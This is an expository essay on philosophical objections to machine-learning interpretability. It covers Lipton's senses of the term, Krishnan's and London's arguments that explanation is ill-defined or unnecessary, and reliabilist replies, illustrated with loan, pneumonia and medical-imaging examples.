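# Conceptual objections to interpretability, and whether local or partial claims escape them

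## What is claimed when a model is called interpretable

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it produced a particular output. Beisbart and Räz (2022) note in *Philosophy of science at sea*, their review of the philosophical literature, that computer scientists often use "explainability" for the same thing. Demand for interpretability is strongest where models help to decide who gets a loan, who stays in custody or whether a tumour is malignant. Critics object that the word has no clear meaning, that interpretability is not needed for its supposed purposes, or that an explanation simple enough to follow must misdescribe the model. Defenders often answer by claiming less, either offering to explain only one output or component or choosing one definite meaning for the word. To judge that answer, one needs to know what the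 larger and smaller claims are.

### Why a network with readable weights is still opaque

A trained model is a mathematical function. A lender's model might take an applicant's income, debts and credit score and output a probability that the applicant will repay. In supervised learning, the most common approach, developers choose a general form for the function, with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and collect past cases whose outcomes they know. A training procedure, rather than the developers, then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on those cases. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes the result as an approximation to the unknown function that generated the data. People usually trust the model on new cases because it performed well on cases held back from training.

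The simplest such function multiplies each input by one weight and adds up the results. A neural network passes the inputs through many layers, each of which multiplies them by weights and then applies a non-linear transformation, so the effect of any one weight depends on many others. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar (2025) writes that a human has no chance of following them all.

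Anyone with access to the network can print every weight, and Duede grants that in this mathematical sense the network is fully transparent. But in general nobody can say, in terms of incomes and debts, what a given weight contributes to the result. Beisbart and Räz similarly say that scientists who know all the parameters still cannot easily match the activity of the artificial neurons to features that people recognise in the data.

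Philosophers call this condition opacity. According to Doboszewski and Elder's *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), Paul Humphreys brought the idea into philosophy in 2004 to describe computer simulations, where nobody can directly inspect most of the steps between start and end. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) quotes his later, stricter definition. A process is essentially opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X, given X's nature, cannot know all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process, meaning those that bear on whether to accept its result. Opacity is therefore relative to a knower, so a model can be opaque to a loan applicant and less so to its engineer. And because the definition concerns knowing all of the relevant elements, someone can know a good deal about a model that is still opaque to them.

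Complexity is only one source of opacity. Doboszewski and Elder cite Jenna Burrell's list, which adds technical illiteracy and corporate or state secrecy. COMPAS, the software US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is a black box because its owner keeps it proprietary; its documentation suggests the model is not especially complicated. Disclosure would remove that kind of opacity, but it would do little to make large neural networks less opaque, and the arguments about interpretability are mostly about those networks.

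It also matters what a person fails to understand. Kathleen Creel distinguishes knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, knowledge of how code implements it, and knowledge of how the program ran on particular hardware and data. Duede uses her account, as do Doboszewski and Elder. An engineer can know every line of a network's code and still not know which rule the trained network follows, because training produced that rule and nobody wrote it down.

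### Lipton's inventory

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) concluded that researchers mean several distinct things when they call a model interpretable. He sorted these meanings into two categories, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the model unchanged.

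Simulatability, the strictest form of transparency, requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A linear model with five inputs qualifies, as does a small decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. But Lipton points out that a deep enough tree is harder to take in than a compact neural network. The path that one case follows can be short even when the whole tree is enormous, so someone may be able to simulate each prediction without being able to hold the model in mind.

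Decomposability means that every part of the model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. Lipton's example is a node in a decision tree that stands for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model can be decomposable and still be far too big for a person to simulate. Intuitive explanations of parts are also fragile. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

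Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for unseen data. Lipton denies that deep learning has this property, because nobody can guarantee in advance that its training methods will work on a new problem. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) seems to contradict him, since it counts the training of a network as algorithmically transparent and only the trained network as opaque. The disagreement is mostly verbal, because engineers know exactly which steps they carry out in training but cannot prove where those steps will lead.

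On the post-hoc side, Lipton lists four approaches:

- **Text.** Krening and colleagues trained one model to choose actions and another to describe its strategy in words. The second model's training rewarded resemblance to explanations that human players had given, so its sentences may be plausible without describing how the first model chose.
- **Visualisation.** Mordvintsev and colleagues altered images so as to excite chosen nodes of an image classifier more strongly. Dog faces appeared all over the pictures, probably because the training set contained so many animals.
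- **Example.** A system reports which past cases the model represents as most similar to the new one: this tumour counts as malignant because it resembles these other tumours.
- **Local approximation.** A method describes how the model behaves around one input and makes no attempt at the rest.

A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input or a small region of inputs, while a global explanation covers its behaviour on all inputs. Most of the later dispute about smaller claims concerns local explanations.

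### Five explanations for one applicant

Suppose a loan applicant has an income of £30,000, a model estimates her chance of repaying at 40 per cent, and the lender turns her down. She would get different information about the decision from each of five well-known interpretability methods.

A gradient explanation lists one number per input. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) defines it as the gradient of the model's predicted probability at the applicant's data point. The sign of each number shows whether slightly increasing that input would raise or lower her predicted probability, and the size shows how strongly. Because the gradient describes only very small changes, a positive number for income does not show whether another £15,000 would change the decision.

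*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which returns a short list of weighted features. LIME generates many variants of the applicant's data, records the model's output for each, gives the closer variants more weight and fits a simple linear function to the results. In symbols, it looks for the explanation g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the model f in the neighbourhood that π defines, and Ω penalises complexity. The applicant might learn that her low income counted against her and that her long-standing bank account counted in her favour.

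SHAP divides the difference between the average prediction and hers among the features. If the average is 70 per cent and hers is 40, SHAP might assign −20 points to income, −15 to debts and +5 to the age of her accounts. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where φ₀ is the average and each of the M features has its own φ. When features interact, the contribution of each depends on the order in which SHAP adds them, so it averages over all possible orders.

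An anchor is an if-then rule that is nearly sufficient for a model's output. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, computed anchors for a model of 400 decision trees that predicted whether loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. One rule was that a FICO score (a US credit rating) of 649 or less gives "bad loan". If an applicant's score is in that range, varying their other details should leave the prediction unchanged at least 95 per cent of the time, the threshold they set. A rule's coverage is the share of cases to which it applies.

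A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They look for the smallest such change, but acknowledge that giving the applicant several different options may be more useful, since some inputs are easier to change than others.

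All five could be correct for the same woman, because they make different comparisons. SHAP compares her prediction with the average prediction, the counterfactual compares her with a version of herself who is approved, and the gradient considers only very small changes to her actual file. A lender who claims to have "explained the refusal" has not said which comparison the explanation makes.

### Ways of claiming less

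The unqualified claim is that people can understand the model as a whole. Writers can weaken this claim in at least five ways, and they do not always say which they have chosen.

A claim can cover only certain inputs. Every method in the loan example does this, but they mark the boundary differently. An anchor carries its boundary with it, since anyone can check whether an applicant's score is below 650. With LIME the boundary is vaguer: the fit favours nearby variants, and the person who reads the result has no obvious way to tell whether it also applies to her neighbour. (Philosophers have since tried to define "local" formally.)

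A claim can also cover only part of the model. Molnar's example is a regression with hundreds of inputs, which nobody can grasp as a whole, although each coefficient has its own meaning. Studies of one neuron or one group of neurons in a neural network make claims of this sort. These claims may hold for every input and still leave most of the network unexplained.

Some claims of interpretability are approximate. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one, either everywhere or in one region, and it will usually disagree with the original somewhere. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a user of LIME can estimate faithfulness on the generated variants and report the figure. That figure measures only how well the outputs agree, and a surrogate can match a model's outputs perfectly while reaching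 them by quite different internal steps.

A speaker can also specify what "interpretable" means. It might mean that a trained clerk can simulate the model in ten minutes, which anyone could check by timing a trained clerk on the task.

Finally, the claim can be narrowed to a stated audience and purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), while laypeople may do better with a handful of weighted features. Purposes also differ. US credit law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020). Wachter and colleagues name three things an affected person may want: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to find out what to change next time. Interpretability is still not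 a matter of taste, because I think Beisbart and Räz are right that people differ in which questions they ask, but whether an explanation answers a given question is a matter of fact.

These qualifications are independent. The counterfactual about £45,000 concerns one applicant and is exact, because it gives the model's outputs at two points. A small decision tree fitted to imitate the lender's whole model covers every applicant but is wrong about some of them. Explanations are often both local and approximate, but an argument against one property need not apply to the other.

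### What it takes to escape an objection

Lipton asks that any assertion about interpretability specify a definition. For post-hoc explanations, he also asks researchers to state an objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it. His advice suggests a two-part test for whether a qualified claim escapes an objection. The claim must avoid the fault described in the objection and still serve the purpose for which people wanted interpretability.

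Different objections find different faults in the claim that a model is interpretable. One objection is that the word has no clear meaning, and a stated definition is enough to answer it for the first part of the claim. Another is that the claim misdescribes the model. To answer that, the claim has to be true of the model or come with an honest account of its error. The objection that nobody needs interpretability applies directly to the second part, since it denies that interpretability has any purpose to serve.

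A claim can easily pass one part of the test. The claim that a neural network is transparent because anyone can print its weights is precise, true, and covers the whole model, but it gives a refused applicant nothing to contest and a regulator nothing to check. The sentences from Krening and colleagues' second model risk the opposite failure, because they could strongly reassure a user and still be false about how the first model chose its actions.

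A case from Ribeiro and colleagues comes closer to passing both. They trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out examples. LIME's explanation of a single post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. This fits the training data, where "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism class. The explanation covered only one post and only approximated the model there, but it was enough for its purpose of finding out whether the classifier deserved trust.

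Whether a small claim is enough depends heavily on the purpose. Lipton describes a model, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. Their risk was lower in the data because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the care that had protected them. An exact explanation of the prediction for a patient without asthma might not reveal this danger. A claim about how asthma affected the model's predictions would have revealed it, even if every other input were left unexplained.

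## The argument that the word has no single meaning

Someone who calls a model interpretable, and leaves it at that, could mean any of the properties in Lipton's inventory, from a calculation short enough to redo by hand to a commentary that a second model writes afterwards. Lipton regards this as a fault in the research as well as loose talk. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

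1. People want interpretability for different reasons.
2. Researchers count different properties as interpretability, and a model can have one of them without the others.
3. Researchers often call a model interpretable without saying which property they mean or which reason it serves.
4. Many claims that a model is interpretable are therefore too indefinite to check.

Such claims, he writes, may have "a quasi-scientific character".

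### What people want and what researchers offer

Lipton argues that people demand interpretability because the score developers use to train and test a model leaves out some of what people want from it. For example, an employer wants to hire productive staff ethically and legally, but developers cannot easily write ethics or legality into the score. The score leaves out different things in different cases.

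Even "trust" has several meanings. It can mean confidence that a model predicts accurately, which test results can supply without any interpretation. It can mean feeling at ease with a model, whether or not that feeling is justified. Or it can mean confidence that the model will do well by standards it wasn't trained to meet. A police force might trust a model to forecast crime accurately, but not to account for racial bias in the data or for the effect of its own forecasts on where officers make arrests. Someone deciding whether to hand over control also cares which cases the model gets wrong. If it fails only where people fail too, handing over control does no extra harm, but if it fails on cases people find easy, a human supervisor is still worth having.

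Other motives have less to do with trust. Scientists hope that a model's associations will suggest causes they can test. Doctors may want information to combine with their own judgement. Developers want to know whether a model will keep working once people react to it. Lipton's example is the US credit-scoring company FICO, which chose logistic regression (a close relative of the linear model) partly for its interpretability. Borrowers can still raise their scores by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same, which makes them no more likely to repay. People who are refused something want to contest the decision. Lipton thinks this requires reasons that could turn out to be false and a way to change the decision if they do.

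Human decision-makers are hard to classify if "interpretable" has only one meaning. Some researchers call them interpretable because they can give reasons for what they do. Yet nobody can follow the workings of a brain, and the process by which people decide may be quite separate from the one by which they explain. People are therefore interpretable in the post-hoc sense but not in the sense of transparency.

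Lipton supports the third premise by citing particular papers, but he does not count how many leave the word undefined, so his evidence does not show how common this omission is. He considers the possibility that everyone shares an unwritten definition. The definitions researchers have since written make this hard to believe. Beisbart and Räz compare two of them. Gilpin and colleagues say the goal is to describe a system's internals in a way people can understand, while Murdoch and colleagues say it is to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in the data or in what the model learned. A list of the inputs that most affect a model's predictions could satisfy Murdoch's definition while describing none of the internals.

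### Linear models against neural networks

Lipton tests the common claim among researchers that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He finds that whether it is true depends on which sense of "interpretable" they mean.

If "interpretable" means algorithmically transparent, the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is right, because the mathematics of training is well understood for linear models but not for deep networks.

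If "interpretability" means simulatability, it depends on how much arithmetic a prediction takes. A linear model with 10,000 inputs needs 10,000 multiplications per prediction, which would take a person with a calculator about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A tiny neural network with three inputs, one layer of four neurons and one output needs only 16 multiplications, which would take under three minutes, plus a few additions and a simple non-linear step at each neuron. By this standard, the network is much more interpretable than the linear model.

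Decomposability raises a different problem because it requires every input to mean something to a person. Developers often give linear models engineered features, which are inputs computed from the raw data. For example, a model might receive the slope of a patient's heart rate over six hours, multiplied by the number of missing readings. The weight on that input is hard to explain, even though it is easy to print. Lipton says linear models often need such features to perform as well as deep networks, which can work on raw or nearly raw data. He cites his own study with David Kale and Randall Wetzel, in which linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability.

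Networks also have an advantage in some kinds of post-hoc explanation because they learn rich internal representations, which researchers can visualize, describe in words or cluster. Lipton grants that linear models have a better record in the study of the natural world, though he knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

The test case refutes the unqualified ranking but does not reverse it. The deep networks that people want to interpret need far more than 16 multiplications. A network that takes in raw heart rates has meaningful inputs, but Lipton's definition of decomposability also covers parameters and calculations, and the network does badly on both. Neither a deep network nor a linear model with obscure features is decomposable, though for different reasons.

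Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defends linear models against some of these objections. He replies that any kind of model becomes harder to grasp as its inputs multiply, so size is not a special objection to linear ones. However large a linear model is, the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere, so anyone who knows how it behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. He accepts that engineered features can compromise interpretability, but he treats this as a problem about how the model relates to the world and sets it aside to study how well people can grasp the function itself. That is a reasonable way to limit a study, but a doctor explaining a prediction to a patient can't set the problem aside, since the patient will want to know what the inputs mean.

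### Krishnan's stronger claim

Lipton thinks that "interpretability" has several meanings and that a careful speaker can choose one. The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the word and related terms such as "explainability" and "transparency" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. On her view, defining interpretability as a definite property such as simulatability does not solve the problem, because there is no definite concept to check the definition against.

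Pedeferri (2021), summarizing Krishnan's paper in *Against Interpretability*, gives two reasons for thinking the word has no single meaning. The first is that the usual definitions replace one unclear word with another. Defining an interpretable AI system as one its users can understand helps little without an account of what understanding an algorithm involves. The second is that users could be expected to understand different things: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the reasons that justify it. Krishnan stresses that the causes of a prediction can differ from its justification, particularly in neural networks. Someone who asks a person why they gave an answer does not want to hear how their neurons were firing. Similarly, a complete record of the multiplications behind a loan refusal would show what caused it, but not whether the lender had good reason to refuse.

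This is a serious objection to anyone who promises reasons but delivers a record of internal activity. It is weaker as an argument that the vocabulary cannot be fixed, because "what caused this output?" and "what would justify it?" are both fairly clear questions, and a researcher can say which one an explanation answers. Pedeferri quotes Krishnan as saying that she makes no "decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts", and Beisbart and Räz say only that she goes some way towards giving up the notion.

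Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, agree with much of her diagnosis. They think researchers often use "explainable", "understandable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, and that this causes much of the confusion about neural networks. But they see the confusion as a reason to define the words properly, and they offer their own definition.

### Whether many meanings leave no useful concept

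Engineers also use the word "strength" for several properties. Concrete is strong under compression and weak under tension, so nobody can compare its strength with another material's without specifying the load. The word remains useful to engineers because each kind of strength has its own test. If interpretability is like this, unqualified claims about it are defective, but the separate meanings may be sound. That depends on whether each can be made as clear as tensile strength.

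Räz examines models that most researchers already consider easy to understand. He considers only what he calls functional interpretability, which is how well a person can grasp the whole function from inputs to outputs. Even within these limits, he finds no single standard. People grasp a linear model through its formula, input by input. They grasp a decision tree by seeing how its yes-or-no questions divide the cases into groups, and one group's prediction can't be inferred from another's. A small tree need not be linear or continuous, and raising an input such as income could raise its prediction at one point and lower it at another. The only functions that belong to both families are constants, which give every case the same output.

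A single score for interpretability is hard to construct for a similar reason. Räz finds that models generally become harder to grasp as they grow, as they have more inputs, as the curve for any one input becomes more complicated, and as the inputs interact in more complicated ways. But these factors can conflict. A small tree can contain interactions among several inputs, which would count against it on that measure, yet still be easy to follow because each step is one yes-or-no question. MARS, a method that combines features of linear models and trees, has to penalise both kinds of complexity, and Räz finds no theoretical justification for any particular balance between them.

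Räz therefore strengthens Lipton's premise that the word covers several things, but denies that this makes the word ill-defined. He compares interpretability to mathematical proof. Mathematicians use very different methods to prove different propositions, yet it is comparatively easy to check whether a given proof works.

The comparison suits the models Räz studies, where the aim is always to grasp a function and only the means differ. It is less convincing for interpretability in general. Mathematicians who use different methods still agree on what a proof has to achieve, whereas a doctor who wants similar past cases and a regulator who wants evidence of fairness have different aims. His argument shows that some meanings of an ambiguous word can be clear, but not that all of Lipton's senses are clear or that they belong together.

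Beisbart and Räz take a similar position on the whole field. They propose defining both interpretability and explainability in terms of understanding, which can include answers to several kinds of question. They think philosophers should work out the different kinds even if no unified picture results.

A forum post, *EIS II*, draws nearly the opposite lesson to Krishnan's. It proposes counting any valid insight as interpretability if it helps someone learn something about a model or do something with it. One of its examples is that a model will probably share a known bias in its dataset. This policy is sensible for researchers who do not want to rule out useful tools. But anyone could reach that conclusion about bias without looking at the model, so nearly every model would count as interpretable under this definition. A buyer or a regulator would then learn almost nothing from hearing that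 a model is interpretable.

### Sorting claims by what explains what

A more useful kind of pluralism would help people say which claim they are making. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) offers a way to do this using two terms from the philosophy of science. The explanandum is what someone wants to explain, and the explanans is what explains it. If a thrown rock shatters a window, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock is the explanans.

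Supervised learning has several parts that can play either role: the system in the world, the data that developers sample from it, the function from inputs to outputs, the model that computes this function, and the training procedure. Räz identifies a type of interpretability by saying which parts play each role. He borrows the idea from mathematics, where a function's definition begins by stating what goes in and what comes out.

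| What does the explaining | What someone wants to explain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One output | A saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect its classification |
| The model and its training procedure | The whole function | Research on phases of training that might explain why networks do well on new data |
| The function and some new data | The whole function | Feeding new cases to a model whose internals are secret and recording the outputs |
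| The trained model | The data or the system they came from | Using a model of tumours to learn about tumours |

The scheme clears up at least one confusion. Räz points out that a refused loan applicant may not want an explanation of the inner workings of the lender's model, but the best explanation of her refusal may still depend on them. In that case, someone needs access to the model to give her that explanation. People sometimes conflate these two points when they say that the applicant has no interest in the model's inner workings.

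Even when the type is stated, the wording of a question can rule out answers. If the applicant asks why this model refused her instead of approving her, she takes the model for granted. A list of changes that would have got her approved is a fair answer to that question. But it might have been better to ask why the lender uses this model at all, particularly if a simpler one would have worked as well.

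Räz also wants to avoid a pluralism in which any answer that satisfies the listener counts as an explanation. Someone who asks which small changes would reverse a decision needs facts about where the model switches from refusal to approval, and those facts don't depend on what satisfies the person asking. He hopes that researchers can eventually list the reasonable kinds of question and the acceptable answers to each. He admits that nobody has done this yet, which for now makes the scheme more useful for sorting claims than for judging them.

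### Fixed definitions in physics

Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) try to settle the definitions for physics in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, a review for particle physicists, astrophysicists and cosmologists. They define interpretability as how well someone can understand, at least roughly, what goes on inside a model and what leads it to a given output. They define explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing scientific knowledge.

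The review illustrates the distinction with Newton's law of gravity, which would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant had a different value, because its form would be the same. Another example is the formulas that cosmologists fit to simulations to describe how the density of dark matter varies within its clumps, or halos. Cosmologists know what each parameter does to the curve, so the formulas are interpretable, but they cannot say why the curve has that shape, so it is not fully explainable. According to the review, a model is generally not explainable unless it is also interpretable, because people must identify some feature of the model before they can connect it with physics.

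Gambhir and colleagues say that it remains an open question whether their definitions are good, and that their ranking of models is subjective because users decide what they can interpret. Erasmus and colleagues distinguish the same two words differently, and many computer scientists do not distinguish them.

Their definition of interpretability is also somewhat ambiguous. They describe it as primarily a feature of a model's mathematical form, but they also make it depend on access, documentation and whether others could retrain the model. They therefore put proprietary models at the bottom of their ranking, however simple the mathematics. For example, if the formula behind COMPAS, the proprietary software for predicting reoffending, is as simple as its documentation suggests, COMPAS would do well on form and very badly on access. A court that demanded an "interpretable" model under this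 definition would still have to say which standard it meant.

The review then claims that more interpretability reduces every kind of uncertainty that bears on trust in a model. Newton's law of gravitation supports part of this claim. The formula divides by the square of the distance, so anyone can see that it will cause problems as the distance approaches zero. But nobody could tell from the formula alone that it gets Mercury's orbit slightly wrong. Astronomers discovered the error by observation, and explaining it required a different theory. Understanding a model's structure can therefore reveal some of its limits without showing how well it fits the world.

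### When a benefit slides from one meaning to another

Choosing one definite or partial sense of the word answers the charge of ambiguity. But a lender that promises only a model its clerks can work through by hand cannot then rely on arguments about interpretability in a different sense. It needs evidence that such a model provides each benefit it claims.

Suppose a company sells a hospital a model for deciding which pneumonia patients to treat first. Its sales staff argue that the model is interpretable because a nurse can calculate any patient's score by hand in two minutes. They add that interpretable models are safer, and cite the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. A doctor who could read the effect of asthma from such a model might spot the danger. They conclude that the hospital can trust the new model.

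Both of their reasons could be true, but "interpretable" means simulatable in one and decomposable in the other. Suppose the new model has five inputs, each an index that software computes from dozens of entries in the patient's record. The nurse multiplies each index by its weight and adds up the results. A diagnosis of asthma raises two of the indices and lowers a third, so its overall effect on the score does not appear in the nurse's sum. She could do the arithmetic correctly for years without noticing that the model ranks patients with asthma too low.

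The company could still test how the model handles asthma. Its engineers could take several thousand records, change only the asthma entry in each, recompute the indices and compare the scores. Doctors could then judge whether the effect made medical sense. If it did, that would be a good reason to trust the model on asthma, but the evidence would owe nothing to the two-minute calculation, and the engineers could run the same test on a neural network.

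Claims about fairness can shift in meaning in the same way. A lender with a linear model may truthfully say that race is not among the inputs and that anyone can read the weights. This claim is definite and rules out one form of discrimination. It does not show that the model treats racial groups alike, because an applicant's postcode may predict their race well. Checking that would require data on who lives in each postcode and how often the lender refuses similar applicants from different groups, which the weights do not contain.

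## The argument that interpretability is not needed

With the right data, the lender could run that check on a model that nobody understands. Krishnan's second argument starts from cases like this one. People want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or well-founded trust, and according to Pedeferri, she advises pursuing those goals directly, with whatever tools serve them. Defining interpretability carefully does not answer this objection, because a lender could build a model that meets an exact definition of "interpretable" and still gain nothing that a simpler test would not have provided.

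Krishnan and most critics who agree with her oppose requiring interpretability. They can still think that explanations are sometimes useful, and some of them say so.

### Krishnan: other means to the same ends

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, sets out Krishnan's argument separately for each purpose that interpretability is meant to serve. One such purpose is justification, since someone who acts on a model's output needs good grounds for believing it. Krishnan thinks a record of reliability can provide those grounds without any account of how the model works.

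Buijsman replies that a model's record describes its performance in general, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. Models do worse on outliers (cases unlike most of the training data) even when their overall accuracy is high. Krishnan could point out that software can flag outliers, but flagging doesn't show which of them the model has handled sensibly. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong, and 40 of those errors fall among 100 scans that the software flags as unusual. The doctor knows to check those 100, but she can't tell which 60 of the readings are correct. If an explanation showed that one reading depended on a label printed on the film, she could discard that reading and keep the others. Buijsman suspects that whether people spot more mistakes this way is partly an empirical question.

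Another purpose of interpretability is detecting discrimination. Krishnan suggests instead measuring how a model treats different groups, testing it on synthetic data and looking for bias in its training data. Buijsman finds this largely convincing, but he cautions that nobody can guarantee such checks will catch every problem, and that they might catch more if people also understood the model. Krishnan leaves room for this, since she calls interpretability "one tool among many which may prove useful against discrimination".

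People also have to reconcile a model's output with other evidence. Krishnan thinks it is enough to learn, through testing and scrutiny of the training data, which features the model and the human expert each rely on. If they agree but rely on different features, each provides independent evidence for the other's conclusion. If they rely on the same features, their agreement suggests that the expert is using the data well but adds less evidence that the conclusion is true.

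Comparing the features that a model and an expert used is more helpful when they agree than when they disagree. Suppose a radiologist and a model both base their judgments on the same shadow on a scan, but only the model concludes that it is cancer. Knowing that they used the same shadow does not tell us which of them judged it better. Two radiologists who disagreed like this would ask each other for reasons, and Buijsman doubts that a list of features can replace that exchange. Even agreement can mislead, because the model and the expert may share a bias.

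Krishnan's strategy also assumes that each purpose is a result that some other tool could produce. Several philosophers deny this for decisions about people's lives. Kate Vredenburgh argues for a right to explanation because people are entitled to present their own interests, plan around the rules that govern them and hold someone to account for mistakes. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman 2026) discusses her alongside others who appeal to personal autonomy and democratic legitimacy. On these views, it matters whether people can influence a decision themselves, even if the outcome would have been the same. Even if an audit found that a lender treats groups fairly, a refused applicant could still be unable to argue that the lender misjudged her.

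A lender could publish its model's objective, error rates and known biases, which would give a refused applicant grounds to object to the system as a whole. Buijsman thinks she would still struggle to challenge her own refusal. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues instead for judging automated systems by their outcomes, because the explanations that a right to explanation calls for are difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from them. If that is correct, the right may be impossible to honour with an opaque model, but the applicant still lacks an explanation she could use to challenge her refusal, and good average outcomes do not replace it.

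### London: treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine should not require AI systems to be explainable, using aspirin and lithium as examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs because they had evidence that they worked.

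Theory has sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. London concludes that hospitals should choose AI systems by their tested accuracy, and that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate ones puts patients at risk.

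London also responds to the case of the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. He says the model correctly predicted deaths under standard care, and the mistake would be to use its predictions to decide who needs care, a task on which nobody had tested it. He would restrict each system to the tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. That would have prevented the harm, but only if the hospital had noticed that predicting deaths and ranking patients by need were different tasks, and one way to notice this is to see how the model treated asthma.

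Buijsman objects to the comparison with drugs. Lithium is a treatment and makes no decisions. The doctor decides to prescribe it, and she can explain that it has helped patients with similar symptoms and, ideally, that trials support it. Other doctors can assess those reasons. A diagnostic model does part of the doctor's job, so its outputs are more like her diagnoses, for which patients and colleagues expect reasons. Buijsman adds that London's cases of harmful treatment show the danger of deciding for bad reasons, which is an argument for finding out what the reasons are.

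This weakens London's analogy without defeating it. A doctor could say that a well-tested model, like lithium, has worked for patients like this one, and Buijsman accepts that people may value their doctors more for a good record than for their explanations. But the evidence for the model would have to be comparable to the evidence for the drug. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while a test on held-out scans measures only whether the outputs were correct. London himself wanted trials that compare a system with standard care and measure its effects on patients before hospitals adopt it.

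An accurate system can also go unused. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends interpretability partly on the grounds that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If clinicians ignore the black box, its extra accuracy does not help their patients.

### Durán and Jongsma: justified belief without insight

Reliabilism is the view in epistemology that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. The believer does not have to know how the process works. On this view, someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing there is a cup on the table without knowing any optics.

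Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this idea to medical AI. If a system recommends a chemotherapy dose and the system is reliable, the doctor is justified in trusting the dose. They do not try to remove the opacity, because they think the justification doesn't depend on removing it. (They also argue that explanation methods would themselves need someone to vouch for them, but that concerns whether explanations are accurate, not whether anyone needs them.)

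Their version, computational reliabilism, requires more than a good test score. Evidence of reliability can also come from mathematical methods, expert competence and the research practices behind a system. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test, but experts know that facial structure does not indicate criminality, so the system would not count as reliable. Anyone can see what this system relies on, because faces are its only input. Experts would find it harder to judge a model with hundreds of inputs unless they could learn which ones mattered. Krishnan would say that testing can reveal this, but the experts would still need to know something about the model besides its score.

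Durán and Jongsma acknowledge in *Response to our reviewers* that commentators worried about offering reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. In a related objection, Buijsman distinguishes whether a doctor is justified in believing an output from whether a hospital is justified in using the system. He addresses only the second, arguing that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions. When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision, so accuracy helps only if that person accepts the correct outputs and overrules the wrong ones.

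Buijsman cites several experiments in which people did this badly. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the output of a system that was 86 per cent accurate and let them reconsider. Buijsman reports that participants were 55.5 per cent accurate without the system and 53.9 per cent accurate with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. This would explain why they didn't improve but not why they did worse, though a difference that small may be chance.

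The opposite problem appeared when Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI help to assess job candidates. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. They also spent less time and clicked less, which suggests that they had stopped checking. People also adjust only slightly to what they are told about a model's accuracy. In a study by Yin and colleagues, participants agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when they believed it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when they believed it was 60 per cent accurate.

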